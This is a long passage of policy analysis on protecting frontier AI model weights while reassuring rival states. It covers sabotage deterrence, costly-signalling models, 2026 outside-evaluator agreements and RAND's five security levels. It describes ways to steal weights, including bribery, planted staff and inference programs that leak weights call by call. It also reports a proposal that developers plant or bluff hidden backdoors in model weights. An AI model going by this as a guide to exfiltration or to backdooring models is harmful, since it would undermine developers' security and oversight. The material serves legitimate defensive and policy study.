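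The proposal would deliberately stop short of the top of RAND's scale of security levels, and this restraint has advantages. It keeps foreign researchers in their jobs, needs no secret site and can begin at once, so a rival has little reason to suspect a bid for dominance. But it limits protection, whereas Møller's non-offensive defence keeps strong protection and gives up the means of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects and to leave their own projects open to the same attacks. In Jervis's terms, they accept a world in which offence has the advantage and try to make it stable through fear.

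A developer may also be unable to achieve the intended level of security. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss a scenario much like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The scenario requires security strong enough to stop models from reaching non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. A suitable level exists only if the security needed to stop the best non-state group is lower than the level at which a rival state can no longer see in or interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect AI to give rogue actors hacking abilities that they lack today, which would raise the minimum security needed. Barnett and Scher leave open whether real projects will fall within the range.

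Tolerating theft by a superpower also makes it harder to keep models from terrorists, because it gives them a second place to steal from. Suppose each holder of the weights independently has a 5% chance of losing them to a non-state group in a given year. The chance that at least one of the two holders loses them is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The real increase would depend on how carefully the thief guarded its copy, which the original owner cannot control.

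One of their suggestions fits badly with any defensive posture. Companies could declare, truthfully or as a bluff, that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, to make thieves hesitate. If a rival state used a stolen model in its power grid or its army, a real backdoor would give the company a way to attack them.

### When a rival cannot see in

Dangerous models spread when security is too weak, but very strong security can look like cover for a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher reflect both worries in their ratings. They rate the risk of misuse as high if companies are lightly regulated and models proliferate, and the risk of war as high if states restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

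*The Manhattan Trap* contains the strongest warning against very good security. Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds these assumptions should fear a race, without defending the assumptions themselves. A nuclear power that expects a rival's AI to make its own nuclear deterrent worthless has a reason to act before the project is complete. It may be able to keep pace by stealing the weights, in which case the leader gains little from its effort. If good security prevents theft, it may use force instead, perhaps in a limited strike on data centres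 and chip factories.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid conflict with its rivals, and find none of them reliable. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide the project, but energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to be careful. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though players in a game have much less to lose than governments do.

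On this reasoning, weight protection removes the less violent of two options open to a frightened rival. However, this reasoning combines two kinds of espionage, copying weights and observing progress, which require different kinds of access. Satellite images can show a government how large a data centre has become without giving it any part of the model. So a developer could keep its weights secret while letting outsiders see how much computing it does and for what purposes. Visibility alone would not calm a rival, because a government that can see a threatening project but cannot copy it is in the position that Katzke and Futerman fear. The project also has to look less threatening, through limits on its lead or on how its owner uses the model.

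How much a rival needs to see depends on what it thinks winning is worth. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If q is the probability that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is therefore the better choice whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a government could tolerate a great deal of secrecy from its rival. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above 50%. A government that expects the winner to gain lasting dominance, and thinks it could control the result, would use the higher value and so need a much clearer view of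 its rival before holding back.

Katzke and Futerman borrow from Coe and Vaynman the idea of a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying but not enough to endanger it. Citing Vaynman and Volpe, they add that dual-use technology makes this harder when its military and civilian uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy. General-purpose AI has both problems. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would have neither because its huge data centres would stand out, but they concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

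Their practical suggestion is to keep the training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. A developer that only wants to guard a commercial product could do the same. If the same data centre serves the public and the air force, a foreign government has good reason to treat its security as part of a military programme. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more speculative solution: AI inspectors would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complies.

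### Defensive-only ideas in German IT peace research

German computer scientists had already tried to apply a purely defensive posture to cyberspace. In *Cyberwarfare*, Johnigk and Nothdurft (2012) distinguished an offensive strategy, which uses computers to attack other systems for military purposes, from a defensive one, which uses technical means to detect and repel such attacks. The article appeared in the members' journal of FIfF, an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. In its Cyberpeace campaign, FIfF made a "purely defensive security policy" one of 14 political demands. It also asked states to renounce offensive strikes and to require the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. In the appeal *Frau von der Leyen, verzichten Sie auf Cyberwaffen für die Bundeswehr!* (2015), FIfF urged the German government and parliament to give up cyber weapons and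 work for an international ban.

The demand for disclosure resembles Møller's missing-link design, in which an army deliberately lacks a component that an invasion would need. Many cyber weapons work only while the target has an unpatched flaw. If a state reports every flaw it finds, manufacturers can repair them, which improves everyone's defence and deprives the state of weapons. A developer whose model discovers software flaws could follow the same rule. Outsiders could count the flaws it reported, but not those it withheld.

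Reinhold and Reuter, peace and security researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, explain that a wider commitment to defence is difficult to enforce because people who analyse attacks and search for weak points to protect a network also learn how to attack one. The researchers see no sensible technical distinction between defence and offence here, so any limit that armed forces place on themselves is "declarative only". They still think such declarations can reduce mistrust, and suggest that a defensive orientation could show in a cyber force's size, training, equipment and place in military operations. Outsiders rarely see these things. A presentation in the OSCE's *The Framework for Arms Control in an Age of Emerging Technologies* (2021) described the cyber forces of dozens of states as working in relative secrecy, for both offensive and defensive purposes.

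Dickow (2016) was more pessimistic in *Stellungnahme zur Öffentlichen Anhörung des Verteidigungsausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*. He headed security policy research at SWP, a Berlin foreign policy institute, and told the German parliament's defence committee that both territoriality and the line between defensive and offensive abilities had at least eroded, if not vanished, in cyberspace.

A country can prefer defence even if nobody can define it clearly. SWP (2019) argued that threats of digital retaliation are an unreliable deterrent because it is hard to identify an attacker or to demonstrate a digital weapon. It advised Germany to invest in defence and resilience. SWP's *Shifting Paradigms in Europe’s Approach to Cyber Defence* describes the EU and Germany as pursuing a defensive strategy.

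Some peace researchers have since accepted more active measures. Schulze's *Offensive Cyber-Operationen* (2024), a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, would allow operators to enter an opponent's systems in peacetime to anticipate attacks. Its conditions include a prior risk assessment and a ban on targeting civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime. *Digitale Zeitenwende* (2025), from the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF, presents active cyber defence as an answer to Russia's hybrid warfare. The German government is also drafting laws to expand its offensive cyber powers. One would allow the foreign intelligence service to conduct cyber operations outside Germany, according to Digital Watch's *Germany drafts reforms expanding offensive cyber powers*.

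A developer should find it easier than a cyber force to keep its security work defensive. Isolating machines, encrypting files and restricting access teach people little about breaking into a foreign network, although red-teaming does. The developer's case is harder in another respect, because the model it protects could itself be used for attacks. FIfF wants operators of critical infrastructure to disconnect their systems from the internet where they can, and a foreign government has little reason to object when a waterworks does so. It has more reason to worry about an isolated data centre that holds a model capable of hacking, because it cannot tell what the owner is using the model for.

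## Formal models of how restraint can be made believable

A foreign government that cannot see what a developer does with its model has to judge the developer's intentions from the behaviour it can observe. A developer's denial that it wants dominance is weak evidence, because a developer that did want dominance would deny it too. Political scientists have used formal models to work out when behaviour is better evidence than words. The answer depends on how much an actor with worse intentions would lose by behaving the same way.

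### When a signal separates the two types

These models call an actor's hidden intentions its "type". A restrained type only wants to be safe, while an aggressive type would dominate others if it could. A signal separates the two if the restrained type gains by sending it and the aggressive type would lose. If T is the value of winning a rival's trust and C is the cost of the signal, separation requires

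T(restrained) > C(restrained) and T(aggressive) < C(aggressive).

Suppose that trust is worth 10 to either type.

| | Restrained type's net gain | Aggressive type's net gain | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A pledge that costs each type 1** | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Nothing, because both types make it |
| **A measure that costs the restrained type 4 and the aggressive type 14** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 14 = −4 | The actor's type, because only the restrained type adopts it |
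| **The same measure, when trust lets the aggressive type win dominance worth 50** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 50 − 14 = 36 | Nothing, because both types adopt it |

In the bottom row, the aggressive type wants to be trusted because trust keeps rivals from acting until they can no longer stop it. To separate the types again, a measure would have to lower the aggressive type's payoff by more than 50 and the restrained type's by less than 10.

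To make restraint believable, a measure has to hurt an actor with bad intentions more than one with good intentions. Both types would adopt a measure that reduced each one's payoff by 9, so a large loss alone does not distinguish them. Letting auditors read a company's internal plans does, because a company with innocent plans loses some staff time and perhaps a few trade secrets, while one secretly seeking dominance loses its chance of achieving it.

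James Fearon's 1997 article on signalling distinguished two ways a state can make its word credible. It can tie its hands, so that breaking its word later would hurt it, or it can sink costs, by accepting a loss now that it cannot recover whatever happens. Fearon was mainly interested in threats, and Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) applied similar reasoning to reassurance, where a gesture has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not risk making it. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* connected signals to military posture. A state that only wants security gives up little by buying defensive forces, whereas a greedy state gives up the conquests it hoped for. Møller's reasoning is much the same, and both arguments depend on observers being able to tell defensive forces from offensive ones.

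### Costs that fall now, later or only on a breach

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lasting ability to get its way in every field. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible. But a rival may attack first if it fears that the United States will gain one, a risk that also worries Katzke and Futerman.

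Patell and Guest use Kai Quek's scheme, which sorts costly signals by when the signaller incurs the cost and whether it depends on later conduct.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Weakness as a signal of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other states' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant state has less to fear from foreign opinion |
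| **Sunk** | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | An aggressive state will pay too, and win the money back through dominance |
| **Instalment** | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | The same |
| **Reducible** | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds in escrow | The deposit may have to be enormous, and states have little experience with such arrangements |

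Two problems affect all four. The first is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A new government may take office, or the same officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Continued diplomacy helps a little with the type-shift problem because it provides new evidence about what a government wants.

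A state could also make itself unable to dominate others, through what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only models that lack the dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them, whoever asks. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. A rival would also have to check every system it knew about and be satisfied that no hidden ones existed. AI-assisted research might still produce weapons that work without AI, and a constrained model might help to build an unconstrained successor.

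One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas resembles non-offensive defence. "Active shields", a concept from Eric Drexler's writing in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would be inherently defensive, which Møller thought no weapon could be. A rival would still have to judge the whole posture, because active shields would matter only if they made up enough of the arsenal. They would also have to recognise an attack without either side being able to fool them. Patell and Guest expect a simpler rule, such as having a missile disable itself when it enters foreign airspace, to be harder to trick.

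Their most practical form of escrow conflicts with weight protection. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. But running a frontier model on those chips would require loading its weights onto them. A participating developer would have to either send a copy of the weights to a place where its own government could not protect them or use the chips only for less sensitive models.

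### What the appendices prove

In the formal game, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal of size m. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose W. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If A exploits it, B loses L, which is larger than W, while A gains G if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If A does not exploit it, both states get 0, apart from any signalling cost.

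Let W be 10, G be 50 and L be 100 (the numbers are invented). If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained A will accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A will accept up to 60, because it avoids the same war and also gains 50. The aggressive type would accept any cost that the restrained type would, so no sunk cost can separate them. The same is true of instalment costs.

With tying hands, by contrast, A incurs the penalty m only if it exploits its advantage, so a restrained A loses nothing by signing the pledge. An aggressive A signs too, because refusing brings a war that reduces its payoff by 10, while signing leaves it with at least 0. B therefore can't infer A's type from the signature. But if m is at least 50, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking the pledge, so B can safely hold off without knowing A's type. The same condition, m ≥ G, applies to reducible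 costs.

A pledge can therefore reassure a rival by binding the signer, even though the rival learns nothing from it about the signer's motives. In the model, a tying-hands pledge can separate the types only under the odd condition that an aggressive A would rather go to war now than hold an advantage and leave it unused. The penalty would then need to be at least G + W, or 60.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that A is certain to gain the advantage unless B attacks, that B's attack always prevents this, and that both sides know how large the penalty is and know that someone will impose it. The negative result for sunk costs also assumes that a measure costs both types the same, unlike the measure above, which cost one type 4 and the other 14.

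Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether Washington would abuse it, but they argue this in the text and do not model it. A small extension of the game supports them. Suppose B thinks there is a probability x that A will gain an advantage and exploit it. B then expects to lose 100x by waiting and 10 by going to war, so it holds off whenever x is below 10%. A modest signal could therefore be enough for a rival whose estimate was only slightly above that level.

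The appendix on type shifts reaches the same threshold. If p is the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before its advantage arrives, B holds off only if p ≤ W/L, or 10% here. The derivation assumes that if A turns aggressive, it will exploit its advantage. That assumption makes sense for a signal that only revealed good intentions. But Patell and Guest apply it to a tying-hands pledge, which is hard to reconcile with it. A penalty of 50 would also stop a state that became aggressive later, unless its gain from dominance had grown in the meantime.

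### Applying the scheme to decoupling

Patell and Guest write mainly about the US government, though they warn that rivals may treat American companies as part of the state. They do not discuss weight protection, so applying their scheme to decoupling (keeping weight protection separate from racing ahead and from intelligence work) is an inference.

A limit on the pace of development reduces any developer's revenue, but it also deprives an aggressive developer of its chance of dominance. Accepting one could therefore be a good signal that a developer is not aggressive. But a developer that can drop the limit at will can also wait, gain trust and speed up later. In the expected-lead example, holding the lead to 6 months compensated the rival for better security only if the rival believed the limit would last. A limit on releases is an even weaker signal, because the developer can keep improving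 unreleased models.

Outside evaluators who can publish what they find help bind a developer to its promises. A developer that keeps its promises loses some secrecy and staff time, while one that breaks them risks exposure. Because the penalty m applies only if the developer is exposed, it must be weighted by the chance of exposure q. The pledge is therefore binding when q × m ≥ G, where G is the gain from breaking it. If the gain is 50 and the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty must be at least 500.

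This is a serious problem for published limits on intelligence work. A developer could announce that its security team will take threat warnings from intelligence agencies but will not help them with operations. Secrecy laws would make a breach hard to discover, so q would be very low and the announcement would be little more than a pledge with a cost of 1 for each type. The announcement could also do harm, because it confirms that the developer does some intelligence work. Patell and Guest similarly warn that new oversight rules for secret AI weapons programmes might suggest to rivals that such weapons are on the way.

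Checks by the rival would raise q the most, and the rival would not have to trust an intermediary. They would also be far riskier for a restrained developer than the other measures, since the inspectors would come from the government most likely to steal the weights. Hardware that confirms a few facts without exposing the model might reduce that risk.

### The commitments of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a proposal that combines two of these measures, a limit on pace and outside evaluators. He argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and he proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Third, democratic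 governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for others. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt outside evaluators too. Elon Musk remarked that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

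Anthropic acted within about a month. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

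OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company is offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

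This is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and that OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) By December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was giving full employee-like access, because both had intellectual property to hide.

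The companies have given the evaluators office space and staff time, and have given up some control over what the public learns. METR (2026) had already concluded that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, in a separate project that began before the September pledge, METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's speed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

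It is harder to find anything Anthropic has given up by pacing so far. METR's estimate mostly covers the months before Amodei's essay, so it cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the proposals voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Until it does, the company would lose little by abandoning them. It has changed such a policy before. According to a list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company revised its safety policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered the critics with his own list of costly choices, including delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell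 to companies based in China and supporting export controls. The last two would do little to reassure Beijing, however much revenue Anthropic gave up.

A foreign government could verify very little of this. It can read the published reports, but it has no inspectors of its own, and the companies choose the evaluators. The assessments announced so far concern model behaviour and the quality of safeguards. None is designed to examine the work a developer does for intelligence agencies. Six people in one company also cannot rule out a secret project elsewhere.

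Redactions also remove some of what a rival would most want to know. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said the company had removed from METR's report the details of what was driving its speed-up, because they were commercially sensitive and publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. His reasons are sensible, but the same details would help a foreign government judge how quickly Anthropic's lead might grow.

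Even perfect verification might not have reassured China, because Amodei said a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He paired the proposal with restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. A developer that wanted to keep its country permanently ahead could accept pacing on those terms. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

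## What each security measure does and what a rival can see

Some security measures leave physical traces that an outsider could inspect, so a suspicious government can learn things from a security programme that it could not learn from a promise. Many of the measures now proposed for AI developers come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. Later proposals have adopted the study's scale of five security levels.

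### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. They used these interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and seizing a data centre by force. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

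The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. For each class and method, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribery scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Planting a spy among job applicants scores 1 for crime syndicates, 3 for a leading state's routine operations and 5 for its top-priority ones.

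RAND assigns each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it blocks. By this rule, defences against bribery start at SL3 and defences against planted applicants at SL4. RAND also adjusted the levels in discussion with the experts. Each level includes all the countermeasures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
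|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption, access logs, login with more than one form of identification |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outside firms |
| **SL3** | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders | Few storage sites, restricted ways to use the weights, two independent layers of defence |
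| **SL4** | Routine operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through two is 9%, through four about 0.8%, and through eight less than 0.01%. These figures understate the risk if one bribed engineer or unknown software flaw can open several layers at once.

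The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about protection against states. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

### What developers can reach now

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It warned that some of the work might take years, and SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that it could take up to five years. That judgement is now partly out of date, because RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 sites for running finished models today, using proven technology. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted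 entry, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is a poor fit for training because researchers who train models change their code constantly.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed plan for protecting training as well. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on items with long lead times, such as buildings and chip features that manufacturers must design in before production. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft does not commit either company to adopting it.

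The US standards agency NIST is also at an early stage. In July 2026 it published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which looks for gaps in AI data centre security. According to a law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft follows from the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security sites.

There is little evidence of what developers do today. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion study about research methods, says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing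 fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important remaining tasks. Several contributors to that agenda work for a company that sells AI security services, a conflict of interest the agenda discloses. Its ranking is still consistent with the Task Force's view that SL5 is some years away.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Under RAND's security levels, developers move weights from laptops to servers (SL2) and then to a small number of centrally managed sites (SL3), so that there are fewer copies for a thief to find. At SL3, anyone who wants a full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people can make copies.

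Most researchers can do their work without reading the weights, by sending the model inputs through a restricted program that returns only its outputs. The security team has to check such programs carefully, because even a harmless-looking one can leak all the weights. For example, if a program returns one requested weight per call, a thief can call it a trillion times. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work inside give full access to the weights, so developers would have to rebuild or isolate those tools.

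Two-person rules guard against insiders with legitimate access. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4, a change must also wait, for example for 24 hours, so that colleagues can notice and block it. Without the delay, a thief who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change at night and approve it before anyone woke up. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the rule with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

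### Limits on outgoing data

Access rules can fail, so higher levels also make it slow to take the weights out. RAND warns that a thief may not need all of a 1,000 GB file that stores one byte per weight. Models still work fairly well with half a byte per weight, and in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Together, these reductions would leave a thief with only 125 GB to take.

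| RAND's example of a limit | Data out per year | Time to leak 1,000 GB | Time to leak 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SL3: 400 KB an hour for researchers running their own code** | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 36 years |
| **SL4: 5% of the weights a year across all network links** | 50 GB | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| **SL5: 50 GB a month from the isolated network by any means** | 600 GB | 20 months | 2.5 months |

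The SL5 figure looks weak because it covers everything that leaves, including disks that staff carry out after several people have reviewed them. SL5 therefore relies more on the reviewers than on delay. RAND advises setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. For this model, the SL4 limit would then be 5 GB a year, and a thief would need 25 years to take the reduced copy.

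Experts argued heatedly over whether businesses could operate normally under such limits. An allowance of 50 GB a year is about 1.6 KB a second. This is enough for 400 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) a second, at roughly four bytes of text per token, which would serve a few dozen people using the model at once. A popular service would need many separately limited sites, and a thief could take a different part of the weights from each.

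The limits also constrain training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange more data than a low-bandwidth link between sites can carry. Thiergart and colleagues would allow larger transfers only on encrypted disks, and acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible. This measure slows development more directly than any other discussed here.

### Secured chips and isolated networks

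Encrypting weights in storage is easy, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. The environment generates its own key, runs only code that the developer has reviewed and signed, and releases only the model's response. Even an intruder who controls the rest of the computer should be unable to read anything inside it.

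The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the software it started with. The signing key never leaves the chip, so another machine can check the signature without trusting the rest of the computer.

Current products fall short of this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that the security models of commercial chips exclude physical attacks, and that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor. No current chip prevents an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

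For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would put the developer's research on a network with no outside connection. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only tested and signed code can run. Experiments that AI systems write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines that cannot reach the weights directly. This is meant to keep research from slowing down. According to the draft, one of the main uses of SL5 is to protect a developer that is close to fully automating AI research.

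The strongest published design for weight protection is meant to protect the activity most likely to give one developer a long lead, and a foreign government would find that purpose more alarming than any lock or cable. But the engineering does not depend on this purpose, and the same enclave could hold a model whose owner had agreed to stop improving it.

### Suppliers, staff and buildings

A spy can compromise equipment before it reaches the developer. At SL5, all software must be written in-house or come from an extremely reliable source, and RAND suggests that national security agencies could recommend hardware suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues have the developer test a sample of its chips to confirm that they reject unsigned code and block the host computer from accessing their memory. They also require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between buildings,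 so that one compromised supplier cannot expose the traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues' vetting scheme has five tiers. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and staff in sensitive posts must report foreign contacts and travel. People in the highest tiers also have verified interviews. The researchers doubt that private vetting can stop a determined state, and say developers may need government help, which would make protection more like counterintelligence.

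Buildings raise a similar difficulty. The security measures are passive and harm nobody, but a developer that adopts them will own a building that closely resembles an intelligence facility. The draft adapts the US government's specifications for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Interlocking doors admit one person at a time, there are normally no windows, and metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers emit. Some racks need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection of this kind outside classified settings.

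### What each measure gives away

None of the measures in RAND's benchmarks involves breaking into an attacker's systems, but they differ in how they would look to a rival. The ratings in this table are inferences from how each measure works and do not come from RAND or the SL5 Task Force.

| Measure | Does it act outside the owner's systems? | Does it hide the pace of development? | Effect on research | Could an outsider verify it? |
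|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer copies, restricted access** | No | No | Slows it slightly | Poorly, since nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
| **Two-person rules** | No | No | Slows it slightly | Only through auditors inside the company |
| **Limits on outgoing data** | No | Very little | Slows it, especially training across sites | Yes, by inspecting the cables |
| **Confidential computing** | No | No | Slows it while the technology is immature | Partly, if the outsider trusts the chip |
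| **Isolated network** | No | Partly | Slows it | Partly, with physical inspection |
| **Supply-chain checks** | Partly, through suppliers | No | Delays purchases | Partly, through suppliers' records |
| **Personnel vetting** | Partly, through inquiries into people's lives | Partly, by discouraging contact with outsiders | Slows hiring | Poorly |
| **Guards and shielding** | No | Yes, by blocking emissions | Delays construction | The building is visible, but its use is not |
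| **Hunting for unknown software flaws** | Possibly | No | Little | Poorly, since only disclosed flaws can be counted |
| **Secrecy about research methods** | No | Yes | Slows the exchange of ideas | No |

Limits on outgoing data are the best of these measures. They operate only within the owner's systems, and if they affect development at all, they slow it. They also take a physical form that an inspector can measure without reading the data, though the inspector would still have to confirm that the building has no second cable carrying data out.

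The search for unknown flaws is the most ambiguous measure. RAND's SL5 includes a team of top specialists who look for weaknesses in the software and hardware that protect the weights. Much of this software and hardware is used around the world, so a flaw in it also gives access to other people's systems. The team's work benefits everyone if the developer follows the disclosure rule that FIfF demanded of states, but it supplies weapons if the developer passes flaws to its government first.

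Keeping research secret is harder to reconcile with reassuring rivals. According to RAND's companion study, someone can give away a useful training technique in a brief conversation, so protecting techniques means restricting what researchers publish and discuss. Guarding a weights file doesn't require those restrictions, so a developer that wants to look defensive could protect the file very closely and still publish how capable the model is and when training ended. The developer would lose some of its advantage, because publishing progress helps competitors judge what is possible.

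Security that slows research might also signal restraint, since delay should hurt a developer bent on dominance more than one without that ambition. But a racing developer also fears theft, and will accept long delays to protect its lead. The signal will also weaken over time. The SL5 Task Force is trying to reduce the burden of strong security, and once that burden is small, adopting it will reveal little about a developer's intentions.

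### Using secured weights to verify an agreement

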